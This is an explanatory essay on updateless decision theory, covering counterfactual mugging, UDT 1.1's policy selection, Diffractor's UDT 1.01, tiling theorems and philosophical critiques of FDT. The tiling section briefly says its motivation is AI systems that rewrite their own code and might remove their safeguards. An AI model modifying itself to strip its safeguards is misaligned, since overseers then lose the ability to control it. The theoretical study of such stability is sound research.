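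EDT: choose the a that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o | a, x)

UDT 1.0: choose the a that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o | π(x) = a)

The second sum is the expected utility, taken over the agent's prior, given that the policy answers x with a. LessWrong's page on UDT describes the change from EDT as dropping the observations. The x in π(x) remains, but it only identifies which response the agent is considering. In counterfactual mugging, "I pay if I see tails" can be true even in a world where the coin landed heads, unlike "I have seen tails and I am paying".

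The definition is circular because the action the agent picks is part of π. Demski and colleagues note that quining solves this problem. Inside the formula, π is the agent's own name for its policy. Until the agent works out what it will do, it can suppose that π(x) is any available action without contradicting what it knows.

UDT 1.0 conditions on a choice, as EDT does, whereas CDT and TDT intervene on a graph. The compact formula therefore doesn't determine whether the agent chews in Yudkowsky's gum case. If the agent's probabilities make "my policy is to chew" evidence for the dangerous gene, the agent will abstain, as an EDT agent does.

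### Counterfactual mugging by hand

Dai models counterfactual mugging as a short program whose input is the side of the coin. (His version swaps heads and tails.) The program sets the agent's balance to $100. If the coin landed tails, it runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S answers "pay". If the coin landed heads, it runs the predictor's routine, which forecasts how S would answer "tails", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "pay". The agent wants to maximise the average of the two final balances.

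Suppose the agent has just received the input "tails" and its mathematical intuition treats the predictor as perfect. The two possible outputs compare like this:

| Answer to "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent therefore pays. The starting balance adds $100 to both rows, so the $4,950 difference between them is the value of a paying policy before the toss.

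After seeing tails, an agent that updates would discard the heads run and compare paying $0 with paying $100. Dai's agent can ignore a run only if the run never calls S with the present input and doesn't depend in any other way on S's answer to that input. After heads, nobody asks the agent for money, but the forecast still depends on S's answer to the input "tails", so the heads run stays in the calculation.

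UDT 1.0 pays only if its mathematical intuition module treats the forecast as dependent on the agent's choice. If the module treated the forecast as already fixed, it would count only the $100 lost after tails, and the agent would refuse, as a causal agent does.

### How Bayesian predictions reappear

Dai's second example shows how an agent that never updates can still learn from experience. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the ball will be red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, so its best possible score is zero. The world program takes a number from 1 to 3,628,800 (10!) that fixes the order of the balls, and the agent wants the highest average score over all these runs.

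Suppose the first two balls were red. An agent that updates notices that three of the remaining eight balls are red and says 3/8. A UDT 1.0 agent asks how its answer to the input "red, red" affects the average over all 3,628,800 runs. Only 806,400 of them begin with two reds, and its answer makes no difference to the rest. The third ball is red in 302,400 of those runs and white in 504,000, so the part of the average that depends on p is

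[302,400 · log₂ p + 504,000 · log₂(1 − p)] / 3,628,800

This is highest at p = 302,400/806,400 = 3/8. The updating agent maximises the same expression with 806,400 in the denominator, and changing that constant doesn't change the best value of p.

In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's predicted probabilities of red are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, followed by three zeros, and its total score is −7.98. It would get the same total for any order, because there are 252 possible colour sequences and the probabilities it assigns to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252. An agent that said 1/2 every time would score −10.

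Updating works here because the answer to "red, red" has no effect in runs that begin differently. In counterfactual mugging, the answer to "tails" affects what happens after heads, so updating changes the result. One commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested that Bayesian updating may be only an approximation that applies under conditions like those in the urn problem. The urn problem is also easy because each prediction is scored separately, so the agent doesn't need to guess what it would say after other draws. When a payoff depends on several answers together, UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate them, which led Dai to revise it.

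### The missing mathematical intuition

The module can't simply run the world programs, because a program that contains the agent will at some point call S, which will start running the program again, and so on without end. A reader of Dai's post suggested a way round this. Wherever the world program needs a forecast of the agent, it calls an "oracle" whose workings the agent doesn't examine. The agent runs the program once for each of its options, using that option as the oracle's answer. In Newcomb's problem, "one box" then yields $1,000,000 and "two boxes" yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

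This works only if someone has already marked the places where the program forecasts the agent. By Rice's theorem, no method can reliably detect such dependencies in every program. One commenter replied in the same thread that an AI has to judge other programs anyway, using methods that are sometimes wrong, and so needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty. The commenter added that a person who formalises a problem with marked oracles may already have done most of the work of solving it. That criticism also applies to Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, which explicitly names the predictor's routine.

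The agent also needs beliefs about its own behaviour in other situations. LessWrong's page compares these to a person's knowledge that she is unlikely to walk into a wall at the next opportunity. The agent uses these beliefs as an input to its calculation, even though the calculation is meant to decide how it behaves.

Dai did not explain how the module should form any of these estimates. According to McAllister, it doesn't need the world programs' full source code, as long as it has enough information to assign the probabilities, but this only describes what the module has to produce. Dai called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder, and he told Yudkowsky, who had congratulated him in the comments, that the proposal had "huge gaps". Ambient decision theory later replaced the module with a search for proofs. Logical induction, a method of assigning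 probabilities to unproved statements, is another candidate for the module's role.

### Turning preferences about the world into preferences about programs

The second open problem in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. In Dai's examples, a programmer has already done this by storing the agent's money in one variable and its score in another. A program that described our universe in terms of particles would have no variable for money or people. The agent would have to recognise which patterns of particles were people and which were computations of its own answer. If it misidentified the people, it could reason perfectly and still pursue the wrong goals.

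Dai wanted the theory to apply to a very long list of worlds. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure also exists physically, and Dai recommended this "Level IV multiverse" as the default setting for a general decision theory. He did so partly because we can't rule it out, and partly because people might care about some mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. His agent would have preferences over all of mathematics and would try to improve the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

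Dai said in the comments that the theory grew out of Tegmark's idea, because if all mathematical structures exist, it is hard to see what consequences could be except logical ones. But this setting makes both open problems as hard as possible. The agent would need a way to estimate consequences in any area of mathematics, and its human designers would have to turn vague preferences into exact ones over every mathematical structure.

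### The prior as a measure of caring

In Dai's mugging program, the weight of one half on each side of the coin is part of the agent's utility function, which determines how much each program's run counts. The mathematical intuition module estimates how the programs will run. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, it can separate the weights from the utilities. The weights then behave like a probability distribution over programs, and the compact formula includes them in the prior.

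After tails, however, the weight on heads can't represent the agent's present belief that the coin landed heads, because the agent has just seen it land tails. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai (2009) considers four interpretations of such weights. The most familiar is that only one possible world is real and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. The second is that all possible worlds are real and probabilities are beliefs about which one we are in. The third is that some worlds are more real than others and probabilities measure how real they are. The fourth is that all possible worlds are real and the weights represent how much we care about each.

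Dai's main difficulty with all four interpretations is that the weights seem arbitrary. A prior is supposed to describe a state of total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. For example, the universal distribution treats the history of the world as the output of a general-purpose computer fed random input. Someone has to specify which computer, and Dai asks where that information could have come from. He leans towards the fourth interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but he admits that this may only add another hard problem to the many we already have about values.

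The caring interpretation helps explain why an updateless agent pays after tails. The agent knows how the coin landed, but it still cares about the heads world as much as it did before, so it gives up $100 in the tails world for $10,000 in the heads world.

A reader objected that if no set of weights is correct, we might as well care only about worlds where everything goes our way. A defender of the interpretation replied that we can't choose our weights at will, just as we don't change our utility function to give everything infinite value. The defender asked whether the reader would spend all his money on lottery tickets if he became convinced that all possible worlds were real. If not, perhaps the reader already cares more about simple, orderly worlds.

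The reader thought this was a good point but still had a doubt. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger, and it had failed. He took this as evidence about what he would experience in future, which seemed to him separate from what he cared about. His doubt is reasonable, because people ordinarily use probabilities to express what they expect to happen to them, and it isn't obvious how a degree of caring could serve that purpose.

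### Selfish values

If the weights are degrees of caring, an updateless agent cares about the same things whatever it observes, whereas what an ordinary selfish agent cares about depends on what it observes. An example appears in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, in which Dai (2011) looks for a way to build a selfish agent. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it prefers the second option, which gives it one unit on average instead of half a unit. But the copy that chooses already knows which copy it is, so if it is still an egoist, it takes the single unit. Before the copying, the egoist would therefore want to turn itself into a different kind of agent.

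A UDT 1.0 agent avoids this reversal because its utility function applies to complete runs of programs, and nothing in a run is marked "me". If the function counts both copies' pleasure equally, each copy will prefer the two units, whoever receives them. The theory doesn't determine whether the function should count both equally, but Armstrong showed with Sleeping Beauty that such choices affect what the agent does.

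Dai considers three ways to make an agent selfish. Its utility could depend only on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. Such an agent behaves like the egoist in the example, and according to Dai it also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The designer could instead give a UDT agent a fixed utility function containing a detailed description of one individual. This agent is consistent, but humans aren't born with such descriptions of themselves. The third design also refuses to pay. It starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

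One reader objected that an agent can point to itself without a description. A computer can store the position of a piece of data, and the stored position still works if someone moves the whole computer. This explains how a person could be selfish without an inborn description of herself. But on a second computer with different files, the same position refers to different data. Likewise, a pointer to "this individual" would refer to a different person in each copy, and the egoist's reversal would return.

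Dai finds it plausible that humans are, or once were, selfish in one of the two inconsistent ways. An AI whose values changed with its observations would freeze its current values. A person might decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and try to restore the values she had before. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values, restore earlier ones or keep their inconsistent decision theory. They might keep it to avoid adopting one that is too alien.

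## Choosing a whole policy at once, UDT 1.1

UDT 1.0 evaluates every answer using the prior, but it chooses only one answer at a time. It treats its answers to other observations as facts to estimate. In February 2010, Dai found that this can fail even when all the answers come from the same program and serve the same goal.

### The red and green buttons

Demski and colleagues illustrate the fault with a game for one agent. Someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing.

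The agent should press green both times. But a UDT 1.0 agent that hears "second time" chooses only its response to that observation. Let p be the prior probability that it presses red the first time. If it treats the two presses as independent, red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so red is better whenever p is above 2/3. The same calculation applies to the first press. An agent that strongly expects itself to press red therefore presses red both times and gets $5. Its expectation is correct, so it has no reason to change after seeing the result.

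The agent would choose green if its prior made it as confident that its presses will match when it chooses green as when it chooses red, because green would then be worth twice as much. UDT 1.0 would also choose green if nobody told the agent which press this was, since both presses would then be responses to the same observation.

The problem also arises without amnesia. In an example on LessWrong's page about UDT, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.0 agent takes the $10 if it is more than two-thirds sure that it would also have taken the $10 after the other result.

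The pseudonymous forum member Diffractor explains the fault in terms of game theory in the first post of the 2024 series *UDT1.01*. The agent's selves in different situations are like players in a one-shot game. If they updated, each would care only about its own situation. Because they are updateless, they all have the same utility function, but this doesn't guarantee the best result. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Pressing red twice is a Nash equilibrium, because changing one press to green would reduce the payoff from $5 to nothing. UDT 1.0 makes each self act as a separate player, so it can get stuck there.

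### Two numbered copies

In the button game, the agent does well if it believes that its answers match. That belief doesn't help in Dai's own example, where someone copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Suppose copy 1 asks what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options appear to be worth nothing, although $10 is available. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options appear to be worth $10. Copy 1 then breaks the tie by a fixed rule and chooses, say, A. Copy 2 reasons the same way, applies the same rule and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.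 If each copy tossed a coin instead, they would succeed half the time.

Some readers replied that the problem is easy, since 1 naturally goes with A and 2 with B. Dai agreed that a person can solve it, but asked whether an algorithm could do so just by considering how its own outputs are logically correlated. He had assumed that it could. He had often described UDT's solutions to earlier problems as finding the best overall function from inputs to outputs, although his procedure only looked for the best output for one input. He suspected that TDT had the same fault.

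### The revised procedure

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, is to choose the function explicitly. In the earlier notation, with f standing for a candidate policy:

UDT 1.1: choose the f that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o | π = f), then answer x with f(x)

UDT 1.0 conditions on a single answer, π(x) = a, whereas UDT 1.1 conditions on the whole policy. McAllister describes the matching change to the mathematical intuition module, which now assigns probabilities to the ways the world programs might run given a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent can do this calculation before it receives any input. If it remembers the policy it chose, it then only has to look up its answer for each input.

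In the button game, the agent compares $10 for always pressing green, $5 for always pressing red, and nothing for either mixed policy. It no longer needs to guess what it will do at the other press, because each policy specifies both. For the numbered copies, the four policies are:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

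The tie is now between policies. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they settle on the same policy. If they settle on the one in the third row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

This solution requires the copies to share a tie-breaking rule. One reader asked what would happen if the two agents ran different programs and received the labels ♠ and ♣ instead of numbers. Neither agent could be sure that the other would list the options in the same order. Another critic pointed out that even copies of the same program may have different amounts of computing power, which can make them reach different answers.

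Nesov had a more general reservation. The agent before the copying obviously controls both copies, so it can coordinate them by choosing a policy, but it is much less clear how a copy that has received one number can control a copy that has received the other. Two strangers could face the same problem without ever having been one agent, and Nesov expected a full theory to solve that case too. UDT 1.1 therefore solves Dai's example but only partly answers the question Dai had hoped logical correlation would settle.

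An agent that chooses its policy in advance can still use evidence, because a policy can give different answers to different evidence. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and every degree of bias is equally likely. The predictor tosses the coin a few times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. The agent is asked for $100 after tails and can receive $10,000 after heads. If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do after seeing those particular early tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay unless the probability of tails is above 100/101. If she instead pays out after heads with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all possible results of the early tosses, the best policy is to pay regardless of those results. UDT 1.1 therefore acts on the early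 tosses only when the predictor's forecast also takes them into account.

### Could a better mathematical intuition have sufficed?

One reader of Dai's post argued that UDT 1.0 needed no correction. Dai had never specified the mathematical intuition module, so one could build a UDT 1.0 agent whose module assigns probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B. Copy 1 would expect $10 from A and nothing from B, copy 2 would expect the reverse, and both would get their $10.

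Nesov called this cheating. Someone who already knows the right answer can always write a module that leads to it, and could just as easily write one that leads to the worst answer. The reader responded with three conditions that don't mention the right answer:

- The module is certain what would follow from each output.
- The agent receives the payoff that the module led it to expect.
- If someone altered one copy's output and left the other copy's alone, the result would be what the module predicts for the altered output.

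The reader worked through every case and showed that only modules that win the game satisfy all three conditions. For example, if both copies chose A, the third condition would require copy 1's module to predict $10 for choosing B, so copy 1 would have chosen B instead.

Nesov was still not satisfied, because two opposite modules pass the test, one for each winning policy, and nothing in the problem favours either. He thought a general method of mathematical reasoning should therefore be uncertain between them. The reader accepted that a builder would need a further rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose between them, and doubted that the three conditions would be enough in other games.

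The button game confirms that doubt. Consider a module that assigns probability 1 to the agent pressing red both times. At each press, it predicts $5 for red and nothing for green, so the agent presses red and gets $5. If someone altered one press to green, the agent would get nothing, as the module predicts. The module satisfies all three conditions, yet the agent earns half of what it could have. The conditions only require the answers to form a Nash equilibrium. With the numbered copies, every equilibrium without randomising is also a best outcome, but in the button game one of them, pressing red both times, is not.

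The objection is right that, for each game, some UDT 1.0 agent wins. But an agent does well in the button game if its module predicts that its answers will match, and in the copying game if the module predicts that they will differ in a particular way. To succeed at both, the module would have to work out which combination of answers gives the best result, which UDT 1.1 already does explicitly.

### The cost of planning for everything

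The number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. With two actions and 100 observations, there are about 10³⁰ policies.

The number of policies grows even faster when observations arrive in sequence, because a policy needs an answer for every possible history. Suppose that at each step an agent chooses one of two actions and then receives one of two signals. Over ten steps there are 1,023 histories in which it may have to act, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. The exponent grows exponentially with the number of steps.

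Diffractor argues that, in general, no search method can avoid having to check every policy. For any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards an agent for following it exactly and punishes any departure. An agent that might be in any such environment can't rule out a policy without checking it. The agent also needs an enormous amount of information before it starts, because a complete description of an environment includes how it would respond to every policy. UDT 1.1 assumes the prior already contains this information, with no account of where it came from. The agent must also foresee every situation it could meet, and make its plan when it knows least.

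### Diffractor's UDT 1.01

Diffractor solves this by considering fewer environments and accepting a policy that may not be the best. The main assumption, "local affineness", is that at every point the probability of the next observation is a constant plus a separate contribution from the agent's behaviour in each situation. Changing what the agent does in one situation then has the same effect on that probability whatever it does in the others.

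Without this restriction, describing an environment for the ten-step agent takes so many numbers that the count itself has more than 300 digits. With it, about four million numbers are enough. The restriction also gives a simple way to measure influence. If switching an action in one situation changes the probability of an observation in another by three percentage points, the action's influence on that observation is 0.03. When there are two actions and two signals, the influences on one observation add up to at most 1, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. So if an early event depends heavily on what the agent does in a few later situations, it can depend only slightly on what the agent does in the rest.

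However, the agent's expected utility can still depend on its actions in combination. In Diffractor's "Surprise Game", the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p as the agent fights. The expected payoff is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Whether a little more fighting would help depends on how often the agent fights already. Diffractor therefore has the agent start from an estimate of its own policy, work out which action would be worth doing slightly more often, and simply do that action. An agent that thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time will fight, and one that thinks it fights more often will play safe. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, they should settle around 1/4.

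This method moves towards a policy that no small change would improve. Diffractor expects such policies to be fairly good in practice, since an agent with many situations to consider has many directions in which to improve. But the method doesn't solve Dai's problem. In the button game, an agent that thinks it presses red more than two-thirds of the time will see pressing red slightly more often as an improvement, so it will stay with red. Diffractor acknowledges that the approach leaves out coordination between different branches.

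A policy can list responses to outside signals, but the agent must calculate expected utilities and influences to choose the policy, and it learns things from these calculations that the policy did not plan for. It could add their possible results to the list, but it would then need further calculations to choose among the longer policies. UDT 1.01 is Diffractor's procedure for acting on such unplanned information. Its main result is that if an agent already has some way of responding to each situation, mixing in a little of UDT 1.01 improves its expected utility at least as much as mixing in a little of any other procedure. The proof needs assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong, and Diffractor could not get the procedure to work with logical induction.

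The agent's beliefs change as it thinks, so it also has to decide which of its beliefs to use. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* makes this depend on the kind of effect. For ordinary effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs. For effects on its past, such as a driver's decision whether to rescue someone who will later owe him money, it uses the beliefs of the past self whose situation was at stake. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch it would be in, which in counterfactual mugging is the agent just before it learns how the coin landed. A fourth term covers cases where an earlier self expected a later one to misjudge the value of an early commitment.

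None of these terms binds the agent absolutely. If a past self made a promise when one life was at stake, the agent may break it when the whole world turns out to be at stake. The agent also no longer has to trace how each action affects every other situation, only how it affects expected utility and the probability of reaching a situation. This reduces the ten-step agent's four million numbers to a few thousand, though the total still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could prevent this growth, but Diffractor has found no principled way to form the groups.

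### When an agent would leave itself alone

A decision theory is more stable if agents that follow it don't want to replace it. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, and they prove several tiling results for UDT. They are interested in AI systems that can rewrite their own code and might remove safeguards.

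In their model, some actions modify the agent by fixing its answers to certain later observations. Every such action has a double that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to do so. A policy's "effective" version replaces each self-modifying action with its double and directly specifies the answers that action would have fixed. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

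The first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that any two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because otherwise agents could get lower expected utility simply for leaving themselves unmodified. For any policy that includes self-modification, the effective version is also available to the agent and, by fairness, has the same expected utility. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

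Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision. That decision fixes every later answer, so no earlier self has to trust a later self to decide well. They prefer results that respect what Yudkowsky and the researcher Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor even if it can't predict what the successor will do. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises, so its earlier self can't know all the answers.

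UDT 1.0 fits this picture better, but its coordination problem gives it a reason to modify itself. Suppose the agent in the button game could press green the first time and also rewire itself to press green the second time. An agent that expects to press red would choose the rewiring, because it would be worth $10 and the agent would otherwise see $5 as the best it could get.

The second theorem rules out such cases with a coordination assumption: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent must judge each of that policy's answers to be at least as good as its own. An agent stuck on red violates this assumption, because it judges a single press of green to be worse although the all-green policy is better. Together with fairness, the assumption implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, the effective version of its policy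 would be equally good and would contain an ordinary action in the same place. By the coordination assumption, the agent would have to judge that action at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are good.

A third theorem gives the agent more of the reasoning to do. It covers only actions that change a single later answer and don't cause further self-modification. Fairness now means that such an action is worth as much as its harmless double combined with the answer it would have fixed. The proof then has four steps:

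1. Modifying the later answer can't be worth more than the best available combination of a present action and a later answer.
2. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later self picks the later answer from the best combination as it would if it fixed that answer now.
3. It is certain that the answer its later self finds best alone is also part of the best combination.
4. It is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, so the best ordinary action now is worth at least as much as the modification.

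This result respects the Vingean principle because the agent knows the rule its later self will follow but not what that self will do. The assumption in step 2 is still very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory doesn't easily allow. Step 3 again excludes an agent that is stuck on red. A variant in the paper's appendix makes a more restrictive assumption, that learning one of the agent's answers would never change which of its other answers is best. So every theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that the fault Dai found doesn't occur. The theorem for UDT 1.1 doesn't need that assumption, because the agent decides everything at once.

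### Strategies in game theory and policies in FDT

A strategy in game theory specifies a move for every point at which the player might have to act, so it is the same kind of object as a policy. LessWrong's page on UDT contrasts the theory with a standard requirement on strategies called subgame perfection. A strategy meets this requirement if it is the best from the start and from every later point, including points that the players would never reach if they followed it. This excludes, for example, plans to carry out a threat when doing so would hurt the player. UDT drops the requirement and judges a policy only from the start. Under the best policy, the agent pays after tails, even though refusing would be better from that point on.

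A second difference is that UDT 1.1 conditions on its policy, so its estimate of what the others do can change with the policy it considers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others' stay fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, UDT 1.1 expects the copy to match whichever policy it considers, so it cooperates. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting alone.

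The policy version of FDT is closer to UDT 1.1. Both rank complete policies by the prior, and both choose green twice in the button game. The version of FDT for single acts sets the output for one input only, so it still has to guess the others, as UDT 1.0 does. In the notation used for UDT 1.1, the policy version is:

FDT: choose the f that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o | do(π = f)), then answer x with f(x)

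The do operator means that FDT intervenes on the decision function, whereas UDT 1.1 treats its policy as evidence. The two can therefore give different answers to Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem, just as TDT and UDT 1.0 can. LessWrong's page quotes Soares as recalling that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs. Soares says Dai hopes that the right dependencies will follow from conditioning once an agent has suitable probabilities for mathematical statements.

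The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a different doubt about FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to calculate probabilities while supposing that a function gives an output it doesn't give, and Schwarz doesn't see why they model this supposition as a mathematical falsehood. UDT 1.1 avoids the contradiction in the same way as UDT 1.0, but it needs a prior that makes sensible predictions for every policy, including those it is almost certain not to follow.

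## Whether it is rational to pay after the coin has landed

UDT 1.1 ranks policies before anything has happened, but the agent has to hand over its $100 later, when it can see that the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier ranking still gives it a reason to pay. One side argues for refusing:

1. The agent knows that the coin landed tails.
2. After tails, paying costs it $100 and brings it nothing.
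3. An agent that knows what each option will yield should choose the option that yields most.

The other side argues for paying:

1. Before the toss, paying after tails was the best policy.
2. The agent would have bound itself to that policy if it could.
3. A rational agent should not need to bind itself. It should simply do what it would have bound itself to do.

Both sides can accept the first two premises of each argument, provided the agent cares only about its own money in the actual world. The arguments conflict in their third premises.

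MacDermott and colleagues argue that agents need not bind themselves, because an agent can get the benefit of a commitment it never made. Suppose an agent facing two transparent boxes sees the million, realises that it would have liked to be committed to leaving the $1,000, and leaves it for that reason. The predictor will probably have foreseen this reasoning too, so such agents do as well on average as if they had bound themselves. A causal agent would pay up to $979,010 in advance for a device that forced it to leave the $1,000, since that is the difference between these agents' average winnings and its own.

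Someone who favours refusing can answer that a commitment is worth having only while the outcome is open. Suppose a householder's fire insurance premium is due in December, after a year without a fire, and the insurer can't enforce payment. If she cares only about money, she won't pay, even though she would happily have signed the contract in January.

### Choosing a certain loss

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives the name "Guaranteed Payoffs" to the third premise of the argument for refusing to pay. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must respect it. His target is FDT, but his main example applies equally to UDT, because it depends on the agent ignoring what it has seen.

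In this example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she expected the agent to take Right. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

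FDT recommends taking Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right on seeing the bomb will almost certainly cost the agent $100, while a policy of taking Left is free and leads to the fire in only one case in 10²⁴. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent values avoiding the fire at more than $10²⁶. But an agent that sees the bomb and still takes Left burns to death to save $100.

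Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, gives a more everyday case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and paying would have no effect on future blackmailers. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at picking victims who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim has already been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

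One reader of Schwarz's review replied that if the blackmailer never errs, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, so the supposed loss is impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant a fallible blackmailer. The reader's argument also doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for money after tails regardless of her forecast. An agent can therefore refuse without contradicting anything it has seen.

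In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski accepts that the agent should take Left. He compares an agent that complains on seeing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favor and then calls the bet irrational. The comparison shows that a good policy can still end badly. But unlike the gambler, the agent still has a choice and can take the other box.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, then what the real agent does on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and UDT recommends Right. The example is a problem for UDT only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

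### Which agents fare better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more utility. MacAskill finds several measures of this in their paper, including the average over many repetitions of one dilemma and the utility an agent gets in worlds other than its own. Most often, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to ask which procedure would give an agent the most utility over its lifetime.

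Whether paying or refusing does better can depend on whether losses are averaged over everyone or only over people who have been threatened. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure costs $100,000, and he threatens everyone who would pay but only one in a million of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1 each, while refusers lose an average of ten cents. But among people who have been threatened, payers lose $1 and refusers lose $100,000.

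Schwarz prefers the comparison among people who have received a threat, because he thinks we should test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and says he can't prove that his own test is the right one. (A reader objected that FDT would pay a sufficiently unreliable blackmailer. With these sums it would, if more than one refuser in 100,000 received a threat, but Schwarz needs only a case in which it refuses.)

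Demski rejects Schwarz's kind of test. He thinks a decision problem is incomplete unless it says how agents come to be in it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do under the whole setup, including that history. Schwarz thinks the history is generally irrelevant to what one should do now.

MacAskill adds that no procedure earns the most in every world. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a parent would be glad to hear that her daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world they live in, and that if people who follow FDT are burned at the stake, the parent should hope her daughter follows a different theory. He also doubts that any standard theory is the best procedure for a real person, who does better with rough rules that a brain can apply in time.

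The word "optimal" raises the same difficulty. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present a case where they say the optimal action is causally dominated, meaning that some other action does better whatever the facts outside the agent's causal control. For a causal theorist, an action cannot be optimal if it is dominated.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the current dilemma. This excludes the world with the stakes. An exchange in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* shows why they need such a limit. A critic argues that FDT's followers would do badly if a government tortured everyone who believed in it. The reply is that for any theory, one can invent a world that punishes its followers, so the example counts against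 none of them.

That reply is right about laws that target a theory by name, but it doesn't explain which other problems are fair. Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of fairness. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. FDT does best on fair problems only if fairness is defined using FDT's own notion of dependence.

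Schwarz and one of his readers worked out an awkward case for FDT. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. Before paying him, she had read about FDT and found that it would recommend returning the $9, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he reasons that he ends up with $11 if FDT recommends returning the money and $10 if it recommends keeping it, so he returns it. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20. Alice would have paid him the same whichever theory he followed, so she isn't punishing anyone. A defender of FDT could say that the Fred who follows CDT is a free rider who profits from a recommendation he ignores, but he still ends up $9 richer than the Fred who follows FDT.

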